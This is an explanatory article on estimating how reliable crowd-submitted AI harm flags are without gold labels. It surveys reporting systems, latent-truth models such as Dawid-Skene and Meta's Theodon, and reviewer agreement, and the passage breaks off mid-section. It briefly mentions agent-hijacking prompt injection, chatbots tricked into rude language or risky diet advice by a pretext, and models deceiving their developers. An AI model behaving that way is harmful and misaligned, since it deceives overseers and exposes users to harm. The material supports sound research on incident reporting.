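# Estimating the reliability of crowd-submitted AI harm flags without gold labels

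## What a harm flag claims and what a platform could report about it

A harm flag is a user's or tester's report that an AI system produced a harmful output or contributed to a harmful event. AI companies, public databases and computer-security organisations collect these flags, mostly from strangers such as customers who press a report button, volunteers who probe chatbots for faults, and readers who pass on a news story. The person who sends in a flag is the submitter. A reviewer, usually another person, may later judge whether the flag is right.

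A gold label is an answer that people accept as correct and use to score other answers. Platforms that collect harm flags usually have no gold labels. They have the flags and perhaps a few reviewers' verdicts on each, but users and regulators want to know how far to trust the flags. This section covers what a platform in that position can honestly publish.

### Who collects flags, and what happens to them

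*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared twelve reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers: one each at Anthropic and Google, and two at OpenAI, for harmful content and for security holes. Three come from cybersecurity (CERT/CC, the US agency CISA, and MITRE ATLAS). The others are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, the AI Vulnerability Database, Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN, and a reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Researchers have added their own schemes, such as WeAudit, where volunteers audit image generators together, and aggregated individual reporting, which would pool many users' complaints to find patterns.

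The twelve have little in common. Three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, and MITRE ATLAS's has 53.

Longpre and colleagues then built their own system, FLARE-AI, so that one report could reach many recipients. They define a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An event that violated a policy therefore counts as an incident even if it harmed nobody.

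A FLARE-AI report has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, a classification of the flaw, a description, the categories of impact, and a timestamp. Contact details, steps to reproduce the problem, evidence files and the policy at issue are optional, so a submitter can file a complete report that names a harm but offers nothing to check it against. This was a deliberate compromise between recipients, who wanted detail, and security researchers, who warned that long forms would put reporters off. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the system on 1 July, when it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

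What happens to a flag after submission depends on who receives it. OpenAI explained in a filing under EU law that ChatGPT users can flag an item in the product or through a web form. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may then review the content, and the company may issue a warning, restrict sharing or close an account. It tells the submitter about any enforcement "as appropriate". In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form from the account of a fictitious 13-year-old girl. The account received one reply in two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This test measured how often OpenAI replied, not how well its staff judged the flags.

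A bounty programme pays for valid reports and sets a stricter standard for them. In March OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems, and its own teams sort the submissions. Someone who reports that an outsider's text can hijack a user's AI agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, a valid report must indicate "plausible and material harm".

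Submitters to the AI Incident Database (AIID) send in a source, usually a news article, and an editor attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. An event that meets all five criteria enters the archive as an allegation, because the database does not adjudicate every factual claim. Its titles are worded to reflect this. In September 2026, for example, the AIID listed a medical transcription tool that "reportedly" added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record.

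The OECD also runs a public monitor, which does not yet take open submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. When articles about the same event get different labels, the event is given the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

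### The missing correctness rate

Longpre and colleagues compared the twelve systems on scope, categories, number of fields, anonymity, sharing and disclosure, but not on how often the reports turn out to be right. The operators' documents discussed here do not include such a rate for harm flags either, though a few come close.

OpenAI comes closest to reporting how reliable harm flags are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish counts of the notices they receive about illegal or rule-breaking content. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company's spreadsheets sort these notices by the violation that the submitter alleged. Reviewers sometimes found a different kind of violation, and they closed other reports after finding no breach of the law or of OpenAI's terms. Under the same law, Automattic, which owns the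 social network Tumblr, publishes the number of notices it received and the number it acted on, and separates breaches of its guidelines from illegal content. Dividing the notices acted on by the notices received gives a sort of correctness rate, but it measures whether content broke a rule or law, not whether it was harmful.

Bounty figures tend to lack either the numerator or the denominator needed to calculate a success rate. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives more than 70 reports from the company's first AI hacking event, in Tokyo. heise's *Google*, an article from a German technology news site, lists the 70 as valid reports but doesn't give the total submitted. It gives both numbers for open-source software, where 62 of 192 reports (32%) earned a reward in 2025. But a reward is a poor measure of correctness, since a programme may decline to pay for a true report that somebody else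 sent first. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million accounts banned by the company in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many user flags were right.

### Three claims in one flag

Part of the difficulty is that a flag can be right in more than one sense. CCDH published an example in which ChatGPT-5 showed what five days on a very low-calorie diet would look like, warned that the diet was unsafe without medical supervision, and offered a more moderate plan. Someone who flags that answer claims that the system produced it, that it breaks a stated rule, and that it is harmful.

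The company's logs or a saved copy of the session could serve as the gold label for whether the system produced the answer. Without such a record, a reviewer can try to reproduce the output, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the system never produced it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports about outputs state how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts. For events in the world, court filings, recall reports and regulators' notices serve the same purpose as logs, and the AIID's editors prefer them when they are accessible.

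For the claim about the rule, the natural gold label is a reasoned decision by the rule's owner, who has the authority to interpret it. OpenAI's considered reading of its own policy is the correct one for enforcing that policy, even if outsiders think the policy is foolish. The decision can still be careless, so a platform would want to know whether a second team reaches the same decision.

Harm sometimes leaves a record too, such as an injury, a financial loss or a court's finding. Many flags have no such record because they concern an output that nobody has acted on, so the submitter is predicting harm. CCDH counted as harmful any answer with instructions, encouragement or information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder. Another careful reader might object that the answer carried a warning and that the researchers sometimes told the chatbot the material was for a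 presentation. A third might reply that a child at risk would ignore the warning. All three can agree on every fact about the conversation. This is a contested flag, meaning one on which informed reviewers disagree because they apply different standards of harm.

Institutions also define an incident differently. The OECD counts an event only if harm resulted. The AIID also counts near harm, such as a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but it usually excludes a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down. It normally excludes a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, though FLARE-AI would accept a report of one. California's law on frontier AI covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is injured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident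 as of July 2025, and Matias and Zhang wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026) that no standards exist yet.

Better drafting would remove some of this disagreement, though probably not all of it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that even reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". Researchers they consulted also observed that chatbot flattery may look trivial in one conversation but become serious across a whole society, and FLARE-AI now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

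In practice, one of these claims can also be true while another is false. A user who tricks a chatbot into rude language has made it break a content rule, but OpenAI's safety bounty excludes such cases because they lack demonstrable harm. Harm can also occur where no rule applies because nobody foresaw the case. If a platform asks its reviewers only "is this flag right?", they will answer different questions, such as whether a rule was broken or whether harm occurred.

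### Four quantities that people confuse

*Flag precision* is the share of submitted flags that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all harms that someone flagged. *Reviewer accuracy* consists of sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct flag, and specificity, the chance that a reviewer rejects an incorrect one. *Repeatability* is how often a flag gets the same verdict from another reviewer, or from the same reviewer some weeks later.

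Suppose that a platform receives 500 flags, of which 100 are right, so that flag precision is 20%. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% judges them all. The reviewer says yes to 90 of the 100 right flags and also to 80 of the 400 wrong ones, 170 in total. The platform sees a yes rate of 34%, well above the true 20%, and 80 of those 170 yes votes are mistakes. In general

share of yes votes = precision × sensitivity + (1 − precision) × (1 − specificity)

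and the platform observes only the left-hand side.

A platform can't estimate recall from the flags alone, because recall depends on how many harms took place. If there were 400 harms and the 100 correct flags concern 100 different ones, recall is 25%, but the total of 400 has to come from another source. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor 9,218 in the spring of 2026. It treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because people report so few of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That shows how much people add to automatic detection, but the percentage covers only known incidents.

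Raising recall often lowers precision. The AI Incident Database tells the public to submit an event when in doubt, which should catch more real incidents but also bring in more doubtful ones. Duplicates make both figures harder to interpret. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, could flood the system.

Repeatability is part of what statisticians call reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose a guideline counts any answer that mentions a drug dose as harmful, and a user flags a chatbot for repeating the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol. Three reviewers apply the guideline and all judge the answer harmful, and they all do so again a month later. Their verdicts are perfectly reliable, but as judgments of harm they are wrong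 every time. Reliability is therefore not enough for validity, but it is necessary, because reviewers whose answers changed at random could not be tracking harm.

### A thousand flags with three votes each

We can compare methods on the same numbers using an invented case in which a platform has 1,000 flags and no gold labels. The platform draws three reviewers for each flag from a large pool and asks each reviewer whether the flag is right.

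| Yes votes out of three | Number of flags |
|---|---|
| 3 | 260 |
| 2 | 240 |
| 1 | 240 |
| 0 | 260 |

Some statements follow from the votes by arithmetic. Reviewers cast 3,000 votes, of which 1,500 were yes. A majority upheld 500 flags, and all three reviewers agreed on 520. If they had tossed fair coins, the expected numbers of flags with zero, one, two and three yes votes would have been 125, 375, 375 and 125, which makes only 250 unanimous. The reviewers are evidently responding to something in the flags. It might be harm, but it might also be the wording of a guideline, as with the paracetamol, or an assumption that most of the pool shares.

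The platform can therefore safely report that "reviewers upheld half of our flags." "Half of our flags are correct" is a much stronger claim, because it requires that every flag have a right answer and that the majority upheld about as many wrong flags as it rejected right ones. The 480 split votes are also hard to interpret, since the dissenting reviewer may have misread the flag or may have understood it and held a different standard of harm. The platform cannot estimate recall, because the table contains no unflagged harm, or retest consistency, because no reviewer saw the same flag twice.

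People who work on such data hold five views about what the platform may report beyond the bare counts. The first is that each flag is right or wrong, and that a latent-truth model, which treats the right answer as unobserved, can estimate flag precision and reviewer accuracy together from the votes. The second is that the platform should report only how far its reviewers agree beyond chance. The third is that experts should judge a sample of the flags, much as an independent panel settled disputes over flaw reports at the DEF CON hacker conference, and that the result should be projected onto the rest. The fourth is that a flag stands when people with different viewpoints, who would normally disagree, both uphold it. The fifth is that judgments of harm follow people's values, so the platform should report who sees harm in what was flagged and who does not.

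## First view: each flag is right or wrong, and a model can estimate which

On this view, every flag has a right answer, but a platform's reviewers don't always find it. Doctors face the same problem when they have several fallible tests for a disease and no perfect one. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Statisticians handle the lack of a gold standard by fitting a latent-truth model to the pattern of test results.

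People who use these models like them because they estimate how many of the flags are right, which is the question outsiders ask. A majority vote gives a verdict on each flag but doesn't estimate how many verdicts are mistaken. A fitted model estimates the probability that each flag is right, flag precision, and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add that an organisation can find reviewers who need training, spot items that are hard to judge, and tighten its guidelines. They note that baseball umpires became more accurate with feedback systems.

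This view fits a flag's claim about harm less well than its claims about what the system produced and which rule it broke. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) concede in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review of these methods, that an objective truth does not always exist, as in medical diagnosis and sentiment analysis.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of the methods descend from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate error rates in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. One of their examples was a set of five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. (Social scientists independently built a similar model, cultural consensus theory, to recover the beliefs that a group shares.)

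In the model each flag has an unobserved answer, right or wrong, and π stands for the flag precision. Each reviewer has a *confusion matrix*, a table with the chance of each vote given each answer:

| | Flag is right | Flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says yes | sensitivity | 1 − specificity |
| Reviewer says no | 1 − sensitivity | specificity |

Each column adds up to one, so each reviewer's matrix has two unknown numbers. With more than two possible answers, the matrix is larger but the method is the same.

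The main assumption is conditional independence: given the right answer, one reviewer's mistake says nothing about another's. This lets us multiply the chances of the separate votes. Suppose reviewers A and B say yes to a flag and C says no. Writing s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the probability of those three votes is

π × s_A × s_B × (1 − s_C) + (1 − π) × (1 − c_A) × (1 − c_B) × c_C

The first product covers the case where the flag is right and C missed it. The second covers the case where the flag is wrong and A and B are both mistaken. Multiplying the sums for all the flags gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole set of votes for given values of π, s and c. Dawid and Skene's estimates are the values that maximize the likelihood.

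Because every factor is a sum of two cases, there is usually no simple formula for the maximum. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm approaches it by alternating two steps. In the E step, the analyst takes the current estimates as true and calculates the probability that each flag is right, which is the first product above divided by the sum of both. In the M step, the analyst updates the estimates, counting a flag with probability 0.8 as 0.8 of a right flag and 0.2 of a wrong one. A's new sensitivity is A's yes votes on right flags divided by all the right flags that A judged, with both counted in fractions. Specificity is calculated in the same way from A's no votes on wrong flags, and the new π is the average probability. The analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

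Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the algorithm may settle on a local peak rather than the highest one. The starting values therefore matter, and analysts often base them on the votes.

### The thousand flags under one shared accuracy

Of the 1,000 flags in the example, 260 have three yes votes, 240 have two, 240 have one and 260 have none. In the simplest version of the model, every reviewer has the same accuracy *p* on both right and wrong flags.

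We can start by using each flag's share of yes votes as its probability of being right. A flag with three yes votes then counts as certainly right, and a flag with none as certainly wrong. Either way, all three votes count as correct, so the 520 unanimous flags contribute 1,560 correct votes. A flag with two yes votes has a two-thirds chance of being right, in which case two votes were correct, and a one-third chance of being wrong, in which case one was. That averages 5/3 correct votes, and the same holds for a flag with one yes vote, so the 480 split flags contribute 800. The total is 2,360 correct votes out of 3,000, an accuracy of 0.787.

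With that accuracy and a π of 0.5, the next E step gives new probabilities, and the M step raises the accuracy to 0.796.

| Round | Three yes | Two yes | One yes | None | New estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.787 | 0.213 | 0.020 | 0.796 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.796 | 0.204 | 0.017 | 0.799 |
| Limit | 0.985 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0.800 |

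The model estimates that half the flags are right and that a reviewer judges a flag correctly four times in five. A flag with three yes votes is then right with probability 0.985, and one with two yes votes with probability 0.80. We can call this the *random-error account* of the table, since it assumes that reviewers disagree only because each of them misjudges one flag in five at random.

On this view, the platform can also estimate how often its majority verdicts are wrong. About 4 of the 260 flags with three yes votes are wrong, as are about 48 of the 240 with two. So the majority has upheld about 52 wrong flags and, by symmetry, rejected about 52 right ones. The model doesn't overturn any verdict here. According to Han and colleagues, majority voting is equivalent to picking the more likely answer in a model where all reviewers are equally accurate. That holds when right and wrong flags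 are about equally common, as they are here. If only a tenth of the flags were right and reviewers were just as accurate, a flag with two yes votes would have only a 0.31 probability of being right, because many wrong flags would also get two yes votes.

### The mirror solution

A shorter way to get the 0.80 is to use the share of unanimous flags. Three reviewers agree when all are correct or all are mistaken, which happens with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, or 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*). The observed share is 0.52, so *p*(1 − *p*) must be 0.16. That equation has two solutions, *p* = 0.80 and *p* = 0.20.

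The second solution fits the votes exactly as well as the first. In it, the reviewers are wrong four times in five, and a flag with three yes votes has a probability of only 0.015 of being right. Flag precision is 50% in both solutions because the example is symmetrical, but it usually differs between them. The reviewer in the previous section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and judged flags with a precision of 20%. The mirror image has a precision of 80%, a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 10%, and it predicts the same yes rate of 34%. More votes from similar reviewers would not help choose between the two solutions, because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout leaves every predicted count unchanged.

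To rule out the mirror solution, the analyst assumes that reviewers say yes to right flags more often than to wrong ones, which means that sensitivity plus specificity exceeds one. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, prove that only one solution remains under this condition if each item has at least three conditionally independent ratings and the items include both right and wrong ones. The condition is quite weak. One small AI model in their tests accepted 78.6% of wrong answers and still satisfied it, because it accepted an even larger share of right ones.

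The assumption normally looks safe for a harm platform, but an organised campaign could make it false. If a company's fans joined the reviewer pool to reject true reports, they might become the majority. A model that estimates each reviewer separately can detect a hostile minority and reverse its votes, but Han and colleagues call a hostile majority an open problem. A few flags with known answers would identify the correct solution. Zhang and Martinez show that with such a labelled subset, the analyst can drop the assumption and needs only two ratings per item.

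### Why three reviewers are the usual minimum

Walter and Irwig explain the minimum by counting. When R reviewers all judge every flag, the unknowns are R sensitivities, R specificities and one precision. The votes can form 2^R patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data provide 2^R − 1 independent numbers.

| Reviewers | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
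| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

The 1,000-flag table records how many reviewers said yes to each flag, not which ones, so the platform can estimate only the pool's average sensitivity and specificity. With the share of flags that are right, that makes three unknowns. The table supplies three independent numbers if each flag gets three votes, but only two if each gets two.

A calculation shows what goes wrong with two. Suppose that each flag had only two votes and that the random-error account were true. The platform would expect 340 flags with two yes votes, 320 with one and 340 with none. But it would expect the same counts if only 30% of flags were right and reviewers had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 70%. It could not tell a precision of 50% from one of 30%. A third vote separates the two stories. The second one predicts about 284, 169, 311 and 236 flags with three,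 two, one and no yes votes, which is far from the actual table. (Two votes would be enough if sensitivity and specificity were equal, but a platform rarely has grounds to assume that.)

With three reviewers, each with a separate sensitivity and specificity, the model has as many unknowns as the data have numbers, so its perfect fit to the 1,000 flags is no evidence that the random-error account is true. With a fourth named reviewer, the data have six more numbers than the model has unknowns, which makes it possible to test the fit. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five reviewers as a compromise between this benefit and the computing effort, which was a bigger concern in 1988.

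Even when there are enough counts to solve for the unknowns, the estimates may be imprecise. In Walter and Irwig's main example, three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men were affected, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. It estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of affected men, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points. These estimates are imprecise because few of the men were affected. A platform where few flags are right would also get imprecise estimates of sensitivity.

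Reviewers also have to judge some of the same flags. Ibrahim and colleagues describe results showing that the model has a unique solution, apart from the mirror, if three reviewers judge enough of the same items and none of them votes without regard to the truth. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, proved that overlaps between pairs can be enough when the crowd includes at least one well-trained member, and suggested assigning work so that every pair has some items in common. That is hard with a large volunteer pool. If 300 people cast the 3,000 votes in our example, each would judge ten flags, and a typical pair would share none. The platform could estimate how good its pool is on average, but could learn very little about any one volunteer.

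All these results also require conditional independence, and Zhang and Martinez found that it failed for every AI model they asked to rate the same items repeatedly.

### Hard flags, careless reviewers and volunteers with few votes

Dawid and Skene's model makes every flag equally hard for a given reviewer. That's unrealistic, since a death threat is easier to judge than a subtly misleading dose of medicine. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, therefore gave each item its own difficulty. In their model, GLAD, the probability that a reviewer is correct is

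1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the reviewer's ability and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right about 80% of the time when β is 0.7, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1, where the item is much harder. A negative α describes someone who tends to give the opposite of the right answer.

In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, and fifty labellers, GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The simulation favoured GLAD because its data contained the kind of difficulty that GLAD models. Han and colleagues give better evidence that difficulty matters. They fitted 18 models to about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had each judged for early decay, then generated artificial votes from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones. Only three models passed the check, and all three included item difficulty.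 Dawid-Skene failed because it predicted too many split votes. On a second dataset, in which online workers judged whether one sentence implied another, no model reproduced the votes per item well.

Other extensions deal with reviewers who don't pay attention. MACE, a model from computational linguistics, assumes that on each item a reviewer either knows and gives the right answer or ignores the item and votes from habit, for instance by always clicking yes. It estimates how often each reviewer does each. Inattention could also explain the 80% in our example. Reviewers who pay attention to 60% of flags and toss a coin on the rest would be right on 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. We can't tell from the votes alone whether reviewers are careful and sometimes err or are careless and sometimes guess correctly. A platform would still want to know, because careful reviewers might need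 better guidelines, while careless ones might need to be replaced.

Hierarchical Bayesian versions are meant for reviewers who have judged only a few items. Suppose a new volunteer has cast four votes, all correct by the model's estimate. Their raw accuracy is 100%, but a reviewer with an ordinary accuracy of 80% would do as well about 40% of the time. A hierarchical model assumes that individual accuracies scatter around an average for the whole pool, and it estimates both the average and the scatter from the data. If the pool data count as much as ten earlier votes, eight of them correct, the volunteer's estimated accuracy becomes 12 out of 14, or 86%. A reviewer with 380 correct votes out of 400 would stay at about 95%. The drawback is that an unusually good or bad newcomer looks average for a while.

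### Comparisons on data with known answers

Researchers can test these methods on data with known answers by fitting the model to the crowd's votes alone and then counting its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues report results for three datasets from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers judged whether a document was relevant to a search, identified birds, and judged whether one sentence implied another.

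| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote, errors | Dawid-Skene, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document relevance | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Birds | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Sentence implication | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote each time, but on document relevance it still got three items in ten wrong. Its advantage comes from giving more weight to better annotators, so it should shrink when annotators are equally good or when each has judged too few items to distinguish them. More elaborate methods aren't always better. One technique based on matrix algebra got 49% of the sentence pairs wrong, about as many as coin tosses would. In a separate test on medical texts, Dawid-Skene had higher recall than majority vote (0.57 versus 0.45) but lower precision (0.81 versus 0.89).

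Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on a subtler judgment, whether a smile in a photograph showed enjoyment or was merely social. Two certified experts in coding facial expressions labeled 160 images. GLAD matched their labels on 78% of the images, and majority vote matched them on 72%. If any of these tasks resembles judging harm flags, it may be this one, because even trained people find it difficult. However, the labels were expert opinions, so the test measured agreement with experts.

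A platform that publishes probabilities also needs them to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the flags it gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examines this on 39 human-labelled datasets, including data on toxic comments. Shares of votes were underconfident on average, and Dawid-Skene was overconfident. It also proves that the probabilities are perfectly calibrated when the model behind them is true and its parameters are known, so Dawid-Skene's overconfidence suggests that real crowds don't behave as the model assumes or that its parameter estimates are off.

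This is a reason to doubt the 0.985 for our unanimous flags, but it doesn't show how far to lower that figure. On the sentence-implication data with human annotators, Dawid-Skene's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for vote shares. When AI models did the same task, vote shares had the smaller gap, 1.5 points against 8.9 for Dawid-Skene. Singer and colleagues propose a correction that blends several methods and then rescales the result, but the rescaling requires items with known answers, which our platform lacks.

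### Use at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used latent-truth models on a large scale to review content. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement*, by company researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), describes CLARA, a system that estimates how common each kind of violation is, each reviewer's confusion matrix, and the true label of each item. It also treats machine-learning models' scores as if they came from additional reviewers. Facebook asked for another review only when CLARA's confidence in a decision was too low. The company reported that this saved up to 20% of reviews in production compared with majority vote.

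The saving in labour doesn't show how often the decisions were right. The post also plots accuracy against the number of reviews, but the researchers simulated both the true answers and the reviewers' mistakes for that plot.

Human mistakes often depend on how difficult an item is, which the machine's score may reflect. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed this problem in CLARA, and a later system, Theodon, addresses it. In *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022) let the share of violations and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary smoothly with that score. Meta typically has no more than three labels per item, and the researchers chose not to follow GLAD in estimating a separate difficulty for each one. They also started by expecting reviewers to be right about 80% of the time, which steers the model away from the mirror solution.

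Meta used Theodon to estimate how much content on its platforms breaks the rules. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so a classifier first selects likely ones for human review, and the analysis later corrects for this uneven sampling. To test Theodon, the researchers generated artificial datasets using realistic classifier score patterns from two applications at Meta. Each dataset had 5,000 items and ten reviewers, with three labels per item. Theodon estimated the true values more accurately than models that didn't use the score, and its intervals contained the true values more often than those of the closest competing model.

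The researchers also tested Theodon on 4,999 sentences from film reviews with known positive or negative labels. Using three votes per sentence, they scored how well each method ranked the sentences, with 1 as a perfect score. Majority vote got 0.893, a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene 0.928 and Theodon 0.965. The classifier Theodon uses got 0.921 without any crowd votes, and a simpler model that also used the classifier's output got 0.964. Most of Theodon's lead over Dawid-Skene therefore seems to come from the classifier's output. A harm platform could do the same if it had a decent classifier, but it may not have one for new kinds of harm.

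Meta's reviewers were deciding whether content broke a written policy, so this is evidence for using these models to estimate whether a flag is right about rule-breaking, but much weaker evidence for using them to estimate whether it is right about harm.

### Labels for AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply latent-truth models to AI outputs, usually with AI models as the reviewers and often with outside information to anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine two AI models' classifications of how programmers use AI. The usual minimum is three raters, and the study used 400 human gold labels to set the starting values. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated the share of AI-written web pages together with the sensitivity and specificity of the detectors. It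 anchored these estimates with pages from before 2022, treating every detection on them as a false alarm. A harm platform could try something similar by adding reports it knows to be false to the reviewers' queue.

Two papers on AI safety labels used simpler rules. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven AI judges decided by majority vote whether a chatbot's response was harmful. For *ForeSight* (2026), a system that tries to predict harmful answers while a model is still writing them, three AI judges labelled each response. In one set of 1,000 responses from a Llama model, 239 got three votes for "harmful", 85 got two, 123 one and 553 none. The main experiments left out the 208 responses on which the judges disagreed.

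Those counts have the same form as our example, so we can fit the same model if we assume that the three judges are equally accurate and err independently. It gives a harmful share of about 32%, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94% for each judge. A majority vote also gives 32%, and the unanimous cases alone give 30%, so the choice of method hardly affects the overall rate in this dataset. Dropping the split cases has a larger effect on which kinds of responses remain, because it removes the ones the judges disagreed on.

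Newer methods may need less data. *AGORA* (2026) combines scores from AI judges that rate several qualities of a text at once, and shares evidence between the qualities. Dawid-Skene needed several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. But AGORA learns only from the judges, so it inherits any bias they all share, and the paper recommends keeping human evaluation where the stakes are high.

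When data are thin, an estimate can depend mostly on its assumptions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) compared a list of security risks from the non-profit group OWASP with a large collection of AI incidents. It corrected the counts for classification errors, using a single classifier's counts rather than several reviewers' votes. For 16 of the 20 categories, it had no direct measurement of recall on one of its sources and assumed a value of around 1%. It had no measurement of precision on that source either, so it treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Correcting for a recall of 1% means multiplying a count by about 100, so an error in that assumption would matter far more than ordinary sampling error.

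### The figure and its interval

For our 1,000 flags, the estimate of flag precision is 50%. If we treat them as a random sample of the flags that the platform receives, and assume one accuracy for right and wrong flags alike, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 54%. Letting sensitivity and specificity differ leaves the estimate at 50% but widens the interval to between 43% and 57%. Sensitivity and specificity are then each 80%, with intervals from 76% to 84%. The platform has no evidence that its reviewers are equally good at accepting right flags and rejecting wrong ones, so it should use the wider interval. Even that covers only the luck of the sample and the votes, and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. A careful platform would therefore put the assumptions in the same sentence as the number:

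> "We estimate that 50% of the flags we receive are right (95% interval: 43% to 57%), assuming that every flag has a right answer, that our reviewers do better than guessing, and that they make their mistakes independently."

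## Second view: report how far reviewers agree, and claim no more

The estimate that half of our 1,000 flags are right depends on three assumptions that the votes can't confirm. Some researchers would rather not make those assumptions. They would have the platform report how often its reviewers agree, without estimating how many flags are right.

This approach is common in communication research, where people sort newspaper articles or broadcasts into categories, usually without an answer key. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask whether such data reflect properties of the material "on which others could agree as well" or only the coders' quirks. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised one of the main agreement coefficients, distinguishes stability (the same person gives the same answer later), replicability (different people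 who follow the same instructions give the same answer) and accuracy (the answers match a trusted standard). Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but Krippendorff points out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that coders rarely have such a standard, and that if they had one for all their material, they wouldn't need to code it. That leaves replicability as the best measure in most cases. A platform needs it anyway, because a verdict that depends on which volunteer happened to open the flag tells users little about the flag itself.

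Agreement is informative only if reviewers work separately from the same written instructions. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when researchers pick coders who know each other well or have a stake in the result, train them in undocumented ways, or let them settle doubtful cases by consensus. A platform that shows volunteers the earlier votes on a flag, or lets them discuss it first, would get a higher but less informative agreement figure.

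### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of vote pairs on the same flag that match. Three reviewers form three pairs, so all three pairs match on a unanimous flag and one matches on a split flag.

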